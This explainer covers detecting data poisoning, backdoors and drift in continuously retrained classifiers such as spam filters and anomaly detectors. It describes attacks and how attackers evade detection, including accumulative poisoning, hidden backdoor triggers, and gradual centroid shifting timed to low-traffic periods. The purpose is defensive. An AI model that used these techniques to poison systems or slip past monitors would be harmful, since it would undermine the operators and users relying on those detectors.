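An attacker can also choose when to damage a model that learns continuously. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then prepared it for the attack by manipulating 1,000 small updates while keeping accuracy within what they considered a normal range. One more update, on a batch of 100 unaltered photographs, then cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

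The large fall comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only numerical updates to a central server. The attacker could manipulate those updates directly, which gave him much more power than a spammer has. Pang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could only make barely visible changes to the training images. In that simulation, a single update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, or about six if the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch.

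The preparation was also partly visible, because accuracy had already fallen from 83.38% to 82.09% before the final batch. That is 129 more errors on 10,000 test images, and McNemar's test gives z of at least about 2.2 regardless of how many images switched between correct and incorrect. But accuracy fluctuates during continuous training, and one ordinary clean batch in the same study raised it by 0.69 points. An operator who had seen many such changes could reasonably ignore a decline of 1.3 points over 1,000 updates.

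How dangerous this attack is depends on when the operator runs the test. If every update goes into service immediately, users get the broken model before anyone can score it. If engineers score each candidate before release, they see the collapse in accuracy and can block the update. Inspecting the final batch may reveal nothing, because that batch can be entirely honest. The engineers need to go back to a version from before the manipulation began, since the attacker prepared the previous version.

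*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find the poison during the preparation. The method runs each incoming image through the current model and an older version, then measures how much their outputs differ. Poisoned images tend to produce larger differences than clean ones because the attacker designs them around the current model. The method then modifies suspicious images to cancel the poison before the model trains on them.

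A CIFAR-10 experiment compared this defence with two others. One, gradient clipping, limits how much any one batch can change the model. The other, based on adversarial training, modifies every incoming image, suspicious or not. All models started at 86.3% accuracy.

| Defence | After the preparation | After the final batch | After training on clean data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
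| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Modify every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Modify suspicious images | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new method did best under attack, but the much simpler gradient clipping came within about two points of it. With every defence, accuracy still fell at least nine points from the start. In these runs, the preparation alone lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 10.6 points before the final batch, while the same model trained on clean data lost only 1.9. An alarm on a fixed clean test set, run between batches, would have gone off in time.

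Comparing a model's outputs with those of an older version also takes some calibration. When a ResNet was compared with its version from 28 passes through the data earlier, the outputs differed by an average of 0.73 on clean images and 4.02 on poisoned ones. But when VGG-11, another network, was compared with its version from only four passes earlier, the outputs differed more on clean images than on poisoned ones. An operator would have to keep old versions and find out which of them separate clean images from poisoned ones. If an attacker knows about the method, avoiding it weakens the attack. When Zhu and colleagues made the attacker keep the differences small, the fall in accuracy after the final batch shrank from 30 points to about five.

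### Scores by group

Operators can score groups separately to see much of what the overall average hides. Suppose the old filter classified nine of the bank's ten messages in the 2,000-message set correctly, and the new one none. If the two versions were equally good, all nine changes would go against the new one by chance about once in 512 tries. The same change is hard to tell from chance in the overall score.

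But if the provider tests 100 groups at the 5% level, it can expect up to five false alarms from every unpoisoned release. Bonferroni's correction lowers the level to 0.05% for each group. An alarm then requires at least 11 losses, even with no gains, so a group of ten messages could never raise one, even if the filter got all of them wrong. With 50 messages in the group, the test would easily detect an attack that worked on half of them.

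Fifty messages for each of 100 groups could require 5,000 labels, or fewer if groups overlap. Staff can collect extra messages from rare groups as long as they leave them out of the overall score, so that it still represents ordinary mail.

The operator also has to guess which groups an attacker might choose. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a message has an attachment or mentions a bank, define more than a million combinations. Scoring obvious groups, such as mail in each language or from each major bank, protects the users whom an attack would harm most visibly. To find less obvious groups, the operator can use a trusted older model to cluster similar messages in the fixed set, since attackers may define their targets the same way.

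Group scores help little against an attack on a single input. The two images that changed in the average *Poison Frogs!* test would be too few to notice in almost any group's score. Xu and colleagues argue that such attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution, so defenders should find and protect the most vulnerable inputs. A mail provider could add messages it already knows are important, such as its own password-reset notices, to the fixed set. It could then investigate if even one of them changes class, but it could not do this for scams that haven't been written yet.

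### Known attacks in the test set

The most direct way to detect a backdoor is to add attack examples to the test set, as in the 2006 proposal and Bursztein's golden dataset. If engineers learn that spammers use a certain string as a trigger, they can add it to 200 spam messages that the filter currently blocks and include those messages in the set. A new version with that backdoor would let nearly all 200 through, and the engineers would see this whatever the overall score. They should keep these examples secret, because an attacker who knows which triggers they test can choose another.

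This does not help against an undiscovered trigger. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, so staff cannot try them all. Some defences, such as Neural Cleanse, instead examine the model to try to reconstruct a pattern that would reliably change its answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that this approach assumes the trigger sits in a fixed place in the poisoned training items, while some newer backdoors move the trigger around or spread it over the whole image.

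## Detectors that watch inputs or live errors instead

Adding known attacks to the fixed clean set makes it a better test of each new filter, but the set still holds only messages that staff collected in the past, so it cannot show how the deployed filter is handling this week's mail. Two other kinds of detector use current mail. An error-rate detector tracks how often the filter is wrong, which requires fresh labels. An input-statistics detector needs no labels because it compares recent messages, or the filter's outputs on them, with those from an earlier period. Both can raise an alarm while the filter is frozen, when its accuracy on the clean set cannot change.

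### Counting errors on live mail

João Gama and co-workers published the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004, and researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. It needs a stream of messages whose correct labels arrive one by one:

1. After i labelled messages, compute the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Record p and s at the point where p + s was lowest, and call these values p_min and s_min.
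3. Issue a warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min, and start storing messages.
4. Declare drift when p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min. Train a new model on the stored messages and start counting again.

Suppose a filter has made 100 errors on 2,000 labelled messages, and p + s has never been lower. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is 0.49 points, so DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches 5.97% and declares drift at 6.46%. Users then turn against shop newsletters, as in the earlier example, and the live error rate jumps from 5% to 14%. The average error rate, p, rises more slowly because it still includes the first 2,000 messages. DDM issues a warning after about 115 more labels and declares drift after about 240. If the same change came after 100,000 labelled messages with a 5% error rate, DDM would need about 1,550 more labels to declare drift, because p would average over a much longer history.

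ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids that problem by discarding old results. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it at many different points into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. In its simplest form, the threshold is

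ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change, so users don't have to choose its length in advance. This version is cautious and, with 2,000 old results and δ = 5%, needs about 1,250 new ones to detect the nine-point rise. For practical use, Bifet and Gavaldà recommend a refined threshold that detects changes much sooner because it accounts for how little the results vary when errors are rare.

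### Late and missing labels

These calculations assume that each label arrives soon after the filter classifies the message. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) calls that assumption over-optimistic. A lender may take months to learn that a loan was bad, and no error-rate detector can react before then.

A mail provider can get labels faster if it pays for them. Suppose it handles a million messages a day and staff label a random 0.1% of them. At five seconds per label, that is about 83 minutes of work a day, and the 240 labels DDM needs in the example arrive within six hours. A provider with 20,000 messages a day would get only 20 labels a day from the same share and would wait 12 days. Labeling a larger share would shorten the wait but raise the cost per customer.

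User reports are cheaper, but an attacker can fake them, as the shops' rival does. The fake reports can make a frozen filter appear to be making more errors even though it is working well.

Some methods try to reduce labeling by choosing when or where to request labels. *Request-and-Reverify* proposes a first test that checks for signs of drift without labels, and a second that uses labels only to check the first test's alarms. Any drift the first test misses therefore goes undetected. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents CDSeer, a detector that needs labels for only part of the data and is meant to detect concept drift even when the inputs look the same as before. Labeling a small random sample is a simpler way to do the same job, if the operator can wait for enough labels.

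### Comparing inputs without labels

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as the length of each message or the spam score that the filter gives it. Let F_old(z) be the share of old messages with a value of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for recent messages. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all z

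For example, if 70% of last spring's messages had a spam score below 0.3 and only 62% of this week's do, D is at least 0.08. With 1,000 messages in each sample, any D above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level, so the test raises an alarm. With 200 in each, D would have to exceed 0.136. With a million in each, 0.002 is enough, and the test will react to changes too small to matter.

The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change and ignores the sample size. The operator divides the values into bins. If bin i held a share pᵢ of the old data and holds qᵢ of the new, then

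PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

If two bins move from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln 1.2 + (−0.1) × ln 0.8, or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. A move from 50/50 to about 74/26 would reach 0.25. The rule can mislead when samples are small. With ten bins and 200 messages in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09.

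Both methods examine one number at a time, and mail has many. An operator can run a separate test for each and apply Bonferroni's correction. Another approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish old messages from new ones:

1. Label every old message 0 and every recent message 1, whatever its content.
2. Train the classifier on half of the messages.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half. If the two periods are alike, it can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time.

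Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. They have to remove dates and similar clues first, or the classifier will succeed every week for reasons unrelated to spam. If it labels 540 of 1,000 held-out messages correctly, with half drawn from each period, z is about 2.5 and the mail has very probably changed. Engineers can then read the messages that the classifier most confidently called new.

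### Testing the filter's own outputs

The filter already reduces each message to a single output, which is much easier to test than the text. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a result that Lipton published with other co-workers the same year. Under label shift, the class shares change if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs changes, provided the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. That matrix shows how often the classifier gives each possible output for each true class.

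For a spam filter, the condition means only that it blocks spam and wanted mail at different rates. Suppose it blocks 95% of spam and 2% of wanted mail. If a share π of the mail is spam, it blocks

b = 0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)

On Eide's quietest day, when π was 32%, the filter would have blocked 31.8% of his mail, and on his worst day, when π was 90%, it would have blocked 85.7%. An operator who sees only b, the share of mail blocked, can calculate π = (b − 0.02)/0.93.

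That calculation fails if spam itself changes. Suppose half of all mail is still spam, but a new disguise means the filter now blocks only 60% of it. The share of blocked mail falls from 48.5% to 31%. The test detects this drop, but under the label-shift assumption the formula gives a spam share of 31%. The operator would wrongly conclude that spam had decreased, when the filter is missing 40% of it.

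Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, monitor the model's confidence in its most likely class. They trained classifiers on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then mixed in images of the tenth, which the classifiers could not label correctly.

They also measured how repeated testing adds false alarms, a problem that also affects weekly tests of clean accuracy. They ran 10,000 simulations with no drift, testing a growing sample 81 times in each at the 5% level, and 23% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm. Their remedy, the change-point model, tries every split of the data into before and after, as ADWIN does. It compares the largest difference with a threshold that rises as data accumulate, so the operator can set the false alarm rate in advance.

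### Which tests detect a shift soonest

Rabanser and colleagues compared many of these tests on MNIST's handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating or zooming, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images, used a 5% significance level and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

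The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated changes.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probability for each class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's chosen class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old against new, with a second classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

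The probabilities worked best at every sample size, even though most of these changes were not label shifts. This is convenient because operators already have the probabilities, but recording only the chosen class loses much of the information.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 10,000 images, the best method detected all the strong changes but only 54% of the weak ones. When a change affected 10% of the images, the method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. A poisoning attack may affect far less than 10% of incoming mail. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that someone could change the inputs without changing the reduced data, and they do not offer their method as a defence against such an attacker.

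### A change that no input test can detect

Suppose this year's mail has the same distribution P(x) as last year's, and only users' opinions of it have changed. Any statistic computed from the messages alone then has the same distribution in both years, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate still raises an alarm 5% of the time after the change, however many messages it examines. The same holds for tests on a frozen filter's outputs, since f(x) depends only on x.

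*Time to Retrain?* explains that label-free detectors rely on P(x) and P(y|x) often changing together. For example, the "Nigerian money" fraud changed what the word "nigeria" indicated and also made the word more common. But the newsletters themselves didn't change when users tired of them. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which deals with network attacks, likewise warns that drift can make a classifier's decision boundary wrong without changing the distribution of its inputs.

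More elaborate methods have the same limit if they still use only inputs. *STUDD* (Cerqueira et al., 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed one, then feeds the student's imitation errors into an ordinary error-rate detector in place of the missing true errors. The student tends to imitate less well on unfamiliar inputs, and in tests on 19 data streams the method detected drift with relatively few alarms. But both models would treat the newsletters exactly as before, so the student's errors would not change.

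In the newsletter example, the share of all mail that the filter blocks rises by nine percentage points once the filter is retrained on the users' new opinion. A test on the filter's outputs would easily detect that rise, but fake reports would produce the same one.

Input tests can also raise alarms over changes that don't reduce a classifier's accuracy. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the old data were photographs of objects from one side and the new data showed the same objects from the other. The tests correctly reported a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even found a difference between MNIST's training and test images, which most researchers treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

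### When errors and drift come apart

An error-rate detector uses labels, so it can detect the newsletter change. But a change in the error rate is not the same as drift either. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, worked out when the two agree. For a learning method that approaches the best available model as it gets more data, they prove that the trained model's error rises exactly when a new model would do better, provided the lowest achievable error stays the same. If that lowest error changes, the detector can raise a false alarm or miss a case where a new model would do better.

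DDM might raise a false alarm when users' opinions change but the best policy does not. For example, users might once have regarded 95% of a certain kind of advert as spam and now regard only 75% as spam, with nothing in the text to show who will want it. Blocking these adverts is still the best policy, but the error rate on them rises from 5% to 25%. P(y|x) has changed, so this is concept drift and DDM may well declare it, but retraining would achieve nothing.

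The detector can also miss a change that matters. Suppose the filter blocks all mail from two shops that send equal amounts, and users are evenly divided about whether they want each shop's mail, so the filter is wrong half the time. Later, everyone wants the first shop's mail and nobody wants the second's. The filter's error rate on this mail is still 50%, although a retrained filter could now be right every time.

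A rise in errors does not show that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, because a change in the inputs alone can also raise errors. Hinder and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on 11 datasets and changed either the inputs or their relation to the labels, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Both kinds of change lowered accuracy in nearly every combination of classifier and dataset.

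A change in the inputs alone can require a simple model to reverse a rule. Suppose an attachment suggests spam in private mail, but the lack of one suggests spam in business mail. A filter that adds up points for each feature cannot represent both patterns. If its customers change from private users to businesses, the right answer for every possible message stays the same, but the filter has to reverse its treatment of attachments. A decision tree, which can check the type of mail first, could learn both patterns from the start.

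The 2023 survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* calls the connection between a model's loss, its adaptation and real drift "rather vague". It describes the loss as a reasonable guide to when to update a model, but unsuitable for monitoring changes in the world in general.

### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared performance monitoring with input tests during a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. They used a classifier for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the change at a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada.

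The main measure of the classifier's performance was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with a condition than to a random image without it. AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but a test that combined a compressed version of the images with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, both after a delay.

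Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. That is fair, but a stable score was the right result if the classifier was still finding the 14 conditions as well as before. AUROC also ignores how common each condition is, so it is bound to miss some changes in the patient population. A stronger reason to monitor the inputs is that a classifier with no class for a new disease may label it as normal, and a score based on the old classes would not reveal the error.

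The researchers also simulated changes by increasing the share of particular groups of patients. The combined test reacted to a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the difference. With 4,000 images in each sample, which a small clinic might need months to take, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it detected none of the increases they tried.

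Increasing the share of patients from one site changed scores averaged over all conditions by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to change noticeably. Averaging hides a targeted attack on one bank's mail in the same way.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes another hospital application, a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected a sudden change to images from a different equipment manufacturer or to patients of a different age. The model also performed worse on all of these images. An operator therefore cannot assume that an input alarm is harmless, but needs labels to know how much performance has dropped.

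Kore and colleagues suggest using input tests to decide when to collect labels. They also warn that a hospital's hand-labelled evaluation sample may stop representing its patients. An operator with a fixed clean set can likewise use an input alarm as a sign to label a new dated batch.

### How the detectors perform as alarms

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, tested both types of detector on the same data. They paired five error-rate detectors with five classifiers, and ran three kinds of input test with several distance measures. They used three simulated problems, each with ten random versions, and two real ones.

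When the simulated change was sudden, ADWIN detected it in the first possible batch every time, with no false alarms, regardless of the classifier used. DDM missed all of these changes. The input tests were generally less precise. Most of those that caught every sudden change also raised false alarms on 10% to 40% of the batches without drift.

ADWIN did less well under other conditions. When one class was twice as common as the other, it still raised no false alarms but reacted much later, while most of the input tests missed many of the changes. When a change took 10,000 messages or more to complete, the error-rate detectors raised false alarms on up to 100% of the earlier batches. The length of a change should not affect the data before it begins, so the simulated change may have already started to affect those batches, in which case some of the alarms were early rather than false.

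The real data gave mixed results too. In the Australian electricity market, ADWIN identified the week in May 1997 when trade between regions began. One input test also identified it, but most of the others raised an alarm every week. On airline delays, the best detector found the change that began on Friday but also raised a false alarm on one of the two previous days.

Those two days show a weakness of the study. The simulated streams also had only two batches without drift, so detectors had very few chances to raise a false alarm. An operator needs to know how often a detector will raise false alarms over months of normal mail.

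In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) first ran detectors on one simulated stream with gradual drift. They used three classifiers: naive Bayes, which weighs each feature separately; a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and a version of that tree that also replaces outdated branches.

| Detector and classifier | Items between false alarms | Average delay, in items | Drifts missed |
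|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| DDM, growing tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| DDM, adaptive tree | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |
| ADWIN, naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| ADWIN, growing tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| ADWIN, adaptive tree | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |

For a provider that labels 1,000 messages a day, ADWIN would raise a false alarm every four to ten days. DDM would raise one about every eight months with naive Bayes, or every day and a half with the growing tree. An operator therefore cannot rely on a published false alarm rate unless it was measured with a similar classifier. A classifier that adapts quickly can also prevent the detector from finding drift, because it stops making the errors that the detector counts.

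To separate the detector's behaviour from the classifier's, Iovine and colleagues then tested ten detectors with one very simple classifier in nine configurations, on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones, and no detector was best on every measure. All ran with default settings, so tuning might change how they rank.

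Some researchers try to make the model less sensitive to drift. Michel and colleagues argue that a network defence that waits for measurable drift always lags behind an attacker who chooses when to change, so they select features whose statistics stay stable over time. At the end of one test on network traffic, models with these features scored 0.60 on the researchers' own measure of retained performance, compared with 0.38 for models with the basic features. Stable features may reduce the number of alarms an operator needs, but they do not replace alarms.

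### Detecting only harmful changes

An operator usually wants to know whether the filter has become worse, and by how much. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) defines a harmful change as one that increases the model's expected loss. On average, its method detects a change sooner when the increase is larger.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's error rate by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, say two percentage points. The method calculates an upper limit for the original error rate and a lower limit for the current one, and raises an alarm when the current lower limit exceeds the original upper limit by more than the tolerance. If the original error rate was at most 5.8% and the current one is at least 8%, the difference is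 at least 2.2 points and the alarm goes off. A change in the style of the mail that doesn't affect the error rate would not trigger it. The drawback is that this method, too, needs current labels.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer labels. After an input test raises an alarm, staff label only the messages that the second classifier most confidently called new, and the engineers measure the filter's accuracy on those. In the researchers' experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the whole sample would have. This score is not an estimate of live accuracy, because the most unusual messages are probably harder than average. But if the filter handles even those well, the change is unlikely to be doing much harm.

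Ginsberg and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that needs no new labels. They train additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on recent data. If the additional classifiers can disagree more on recent data than on unseen data from the original source, the training data did little to determine the right answers for the recent inputs, and the deployed model's answers on them are less trustworthy. This method indicates harm better than simply comparing inputs does. But it is for covariate shift and would miss the newsletter change, because the messages themselves are the same as before.

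### The three methods side by side

The table covers cases where the change or attack begins after the frozen model was last trained, and where the detectors compare current data with data from before the change or attack. "Concept drift" here means a change only in the right answers, with the input distribution P(x) unchanged. Live errors are measured against honest labels unless otherwise noted.

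| Event | Model | Clean accuracy | Live error rate | Input statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | Frozen | No change | Usually rises | No change |
| Concept drift | Retrained | Falls if the set contains affected cases | Rises, then recovers after retraining | Inputs stay the same, but outputs can change |
| Harmless input change | Frozen | No change | No change | Change, if the sample is large enough |
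| Harmless input change | Retrained | Usually no change, but can fall through forgetting | No change | Change, until the operator updates the reference data |
| Availability poisoning | Frozen | No change | No change, but seems to rise if the detector uses fake labels | Change if poisoned items are common |
| Availability poisoning | Retrained | Falls | Rises, but fake labels can hide it | Change if poisoned items are common or outputs change |
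| Backdoor | Frozen | No change | No change | Usually no change |
| Backdoor | Retrained | Almost no change | Rises only when the attacker uses the trigger, and only slightly if such inputs are rare | Usually no change |

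## Why retraining on recent data can absorb anomalies

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs from it too much. Security teams use such detectors on network traffic and engineers use them on machinery, because they can flag an attack or a fault that nobody has seen before. Normal activity changes, so operators retrain these detectors on recent data, and usually nobody has time to label that data. If it contains anomalies, the retrained detector can come to treat them as normal. This is absorption, and it works as a loop:

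1. A mild anomaly gets past the detector and enters the training window as normal data.
2. Retraining fits the model to everything in the window, including the anomaly.
3. The boundary between normal and abnormal moves towards the anomaly.
4. A larger anomaly, which the old detector would have flagged, now falls inside the boundary and enters the next training window.

Retraining can absorb an anomaly even without an attacker. Suppose a pump bearing normally runs at 60°C, and a detector flags any weekly reading more than three degrees away from the average of the previous four. The bearing starts to fail and warms by half a degree a week. Each reading is at most 1.25 degrees above that average, so the detector never flags it, although after a year the bearing is 26 degrees too hot. A detector that kept comparing readings with the original 60°C would have flagged the bearing in the seventh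 week, at 63.5°C. But it would also have raised an alarm every time a hot summer warmed the pump by four degrees, and avoiding those alarms is the reason to retrain.

If too few users report a new scam, the next version of a spam filter can learn that such mail is wanted.

### A detector that accepts whatever is near the average

Barreno and colleagues analysed absorption in a deliberately simple detector. Each item, such as a web request, becomes a point x, which is a list of numbers that describe it. Training computes the average c of the n training points. The detector accepts a new item if

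‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector accepts an item only if its distance from the centre c is at most a fixed radius r. It retrains only on accepted items, so an attacker can't simply send the intrusion he wants to hide and wait for the detector to learn it.

The attacker can move the centre instead. He does best by sending an item just inside the boundary, on the straight line from the centre to his intrusion. The detector accepts the item and retrains, which moves the centre and the boundary slightly towards the intrusion. He then repeats this at the new boundary. Let D be the total shift of the centre, measured in radii. An intrusion that lies 1.2 radii from the original centre gets through once D reaches 0.2.

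How many items this takes depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, each new item moves the centre less than the one before, because the average includes more and more points. After i attack points,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Starting from 100 points, a shift of five radii takes about 100(e⁵ − 1) = 14,741 attack points.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies the same detector with a fixed-size training window. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one copy of the current average. Every attack point then moves the centre by the same r/n, so D = i/n. If the window holds 100 points, a shift of five radii takes only 500 attack points.

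Most real training windows drop their oldest data first. Kloft and Laskov conclude that this is no safer, and a direct calculation shows that the attacker needs only about 270 points to cause the same shift. The attacker needs fewer points because the first hundred displace the honest ones that were slowing the centre's movement. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing whichever old point is nearest to the new one, which keeps the window more varied. In simulations with 100 points, the centre still moved at a steady pace, and when the data had many dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

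A slow attack needs fewer points and is harder to notice. Barreno and colleagues considered a detector that starts with no honest data and keeps everything it accepts. To move the detector's centre five radii, an attacker needs at least 3,125 points if the detector retrains six times, about 198 if it retrains ten times, and about 55 if there is no limit on retraining. Points that arrive together in one retraining add weight to the centre, which makes later moves harder.

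### Forgetting helps adaptation and absorption alike

A detector that never discards data also adapts slowly to legitimate change. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 normal requests, and normal traffic then shifts by half a radius. It needs another 10,000 requests to cover half that distance, whereas a detector that keeps only the last 100 requests covers the whole distance in 100.

The detector computes the same average whether the new points come from a redesigned website or from an attacker, so a setting that makes it adapt faster to the redesign also lets the attacker shift it faster. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a general tension, in which a learner that takes more from its data adapts better but becomes more vulnerable. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With a window of a million requests, the shift of five radii takes five million attack points, but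 adaptation to legitimate changes slows in proportion.

### Limits on the attacker's share of the data

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a busy website, he supplies only a fraction of it, and Kloft and Laskov prove that this limits him much more than a large window does.

Suppose a share ν of the new traffic comes from the attacker, and honest traffic stays centred where it was. Each attack point pushes the centre forward by r/n. Each honest point pulls it back by D · r/n on average, because the honest traffic now lies D radii behind. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν) · D, so on average the shift never exceeds

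D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long he continues. To move it by five radii, he would need 83% of the traffic. The size of the window affects only how long the attack takes, not how far the centre can move.

This first proof assumes that the detector accepts all honest traffic, however far the centre has moved. In practice, some honest requests fall outside the boundary as it moves away from them. They no longer enter training and no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows and the shift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the detector flags more than a share α of honest traffic, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. The limit on the average shift is then

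D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of known exploit. For each exploit, they measured how far it lay outside the boundary and used the first formula to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Largest average shift | Limit if false alarms may reach 0.5% | Exploits within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
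| 5% | 0.053 radii | 0.058 radii | 0 of 20 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 5 of 20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 20 of 20 |

The critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. To check them, Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack with an exploit for Microsoft's IIS web server, for which the formula gave 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

Sending 15% of the traffic to a popular site would be expensive. It is easier to flood a small site, or any site during a quiet period. An attacker who sends 5% of a day's requests could easily send 30% of those that arrive at four in the morning, which matters if the training window covers only the last hour. Once the attacker has a large enough share, the attack can be quick. If he sends 16% of the traffic and the window is 1,000 requests, the formula gives about 3,300 requests before the IIS exploit gets through,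 about 530 of them from him.

The exploits also lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so a real attacker may need a shift of less than a fifth of a radius, rather than the five radii used to make the mathematics clear.

### What a fixed clean set would show

If the centre moves by five radii, every old normal request ends up at least four radii from the new centre, and the detector flags them all. An operator who tests the retrained detector on a fixed clean set of old normal requests will see its accuracy fall to zero, but genuine drift of the same size would cause the same drop.

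A small shift, by contrast, lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Suppose a single number describes each request, normal values follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the boundary so that the detector flags 0.1% of normal requests. Absorption then moves the centre by 0.18 radii, enough to admit the IIS exploit. The detector now flags 0.35% of the old normal requests. On a set of 10,000, that is 35 false alarms instead of 10, and clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

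McNemar's test would detect this fall if the engineers compared the new detector directly with the original, since z is about 4.3. But if the shift happens over ten retrainings and they compare each version only with the one before, no single step loses more than about six requests, too few to pass the stricter threshold for weekly tests.

A set that also contains the right intrusions, like the special test set proposed in 2006, gives a much clearer result. If the engineers include 200 recorded examples of the exploit, the detector flags all of them before the shift and none after it. In the radius model, the most useful examples lie just outside the boundary, because the detector starts accepting them first. An intrusion ten radii away would still be flagged after the shift, so it would give no warning.

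Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm rule is a kind of fixed-set test, because they measure the false-alarm rate on 500 held-out normal requests. In this one-number example, the exploit gets past the detector while only 0.35% of normal traffic is flagged, which is below their limit of 0.5%. So the rule can keep the centre from moving far but still allow the small shift the attacker needs.

### Absorption in the alarm

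The alarm can absorb a decline the way a detector does. Suppose a provider retrains its filter every month and raises an alarm if clean accuracy falls by more than 0.5 percentage points from the previous release. An attacker, or a slow fault in how the provider collects labels, lowers accuracy by 0.4 points with each release. After twelve releases accuracy has fallen from 95.0% to 90.2% without setting off the alarm. If the provider had kept the same tolerance but always compared against the original 95.0%, the alarm would have gone off at the second release, when accuracy was 94.2%.

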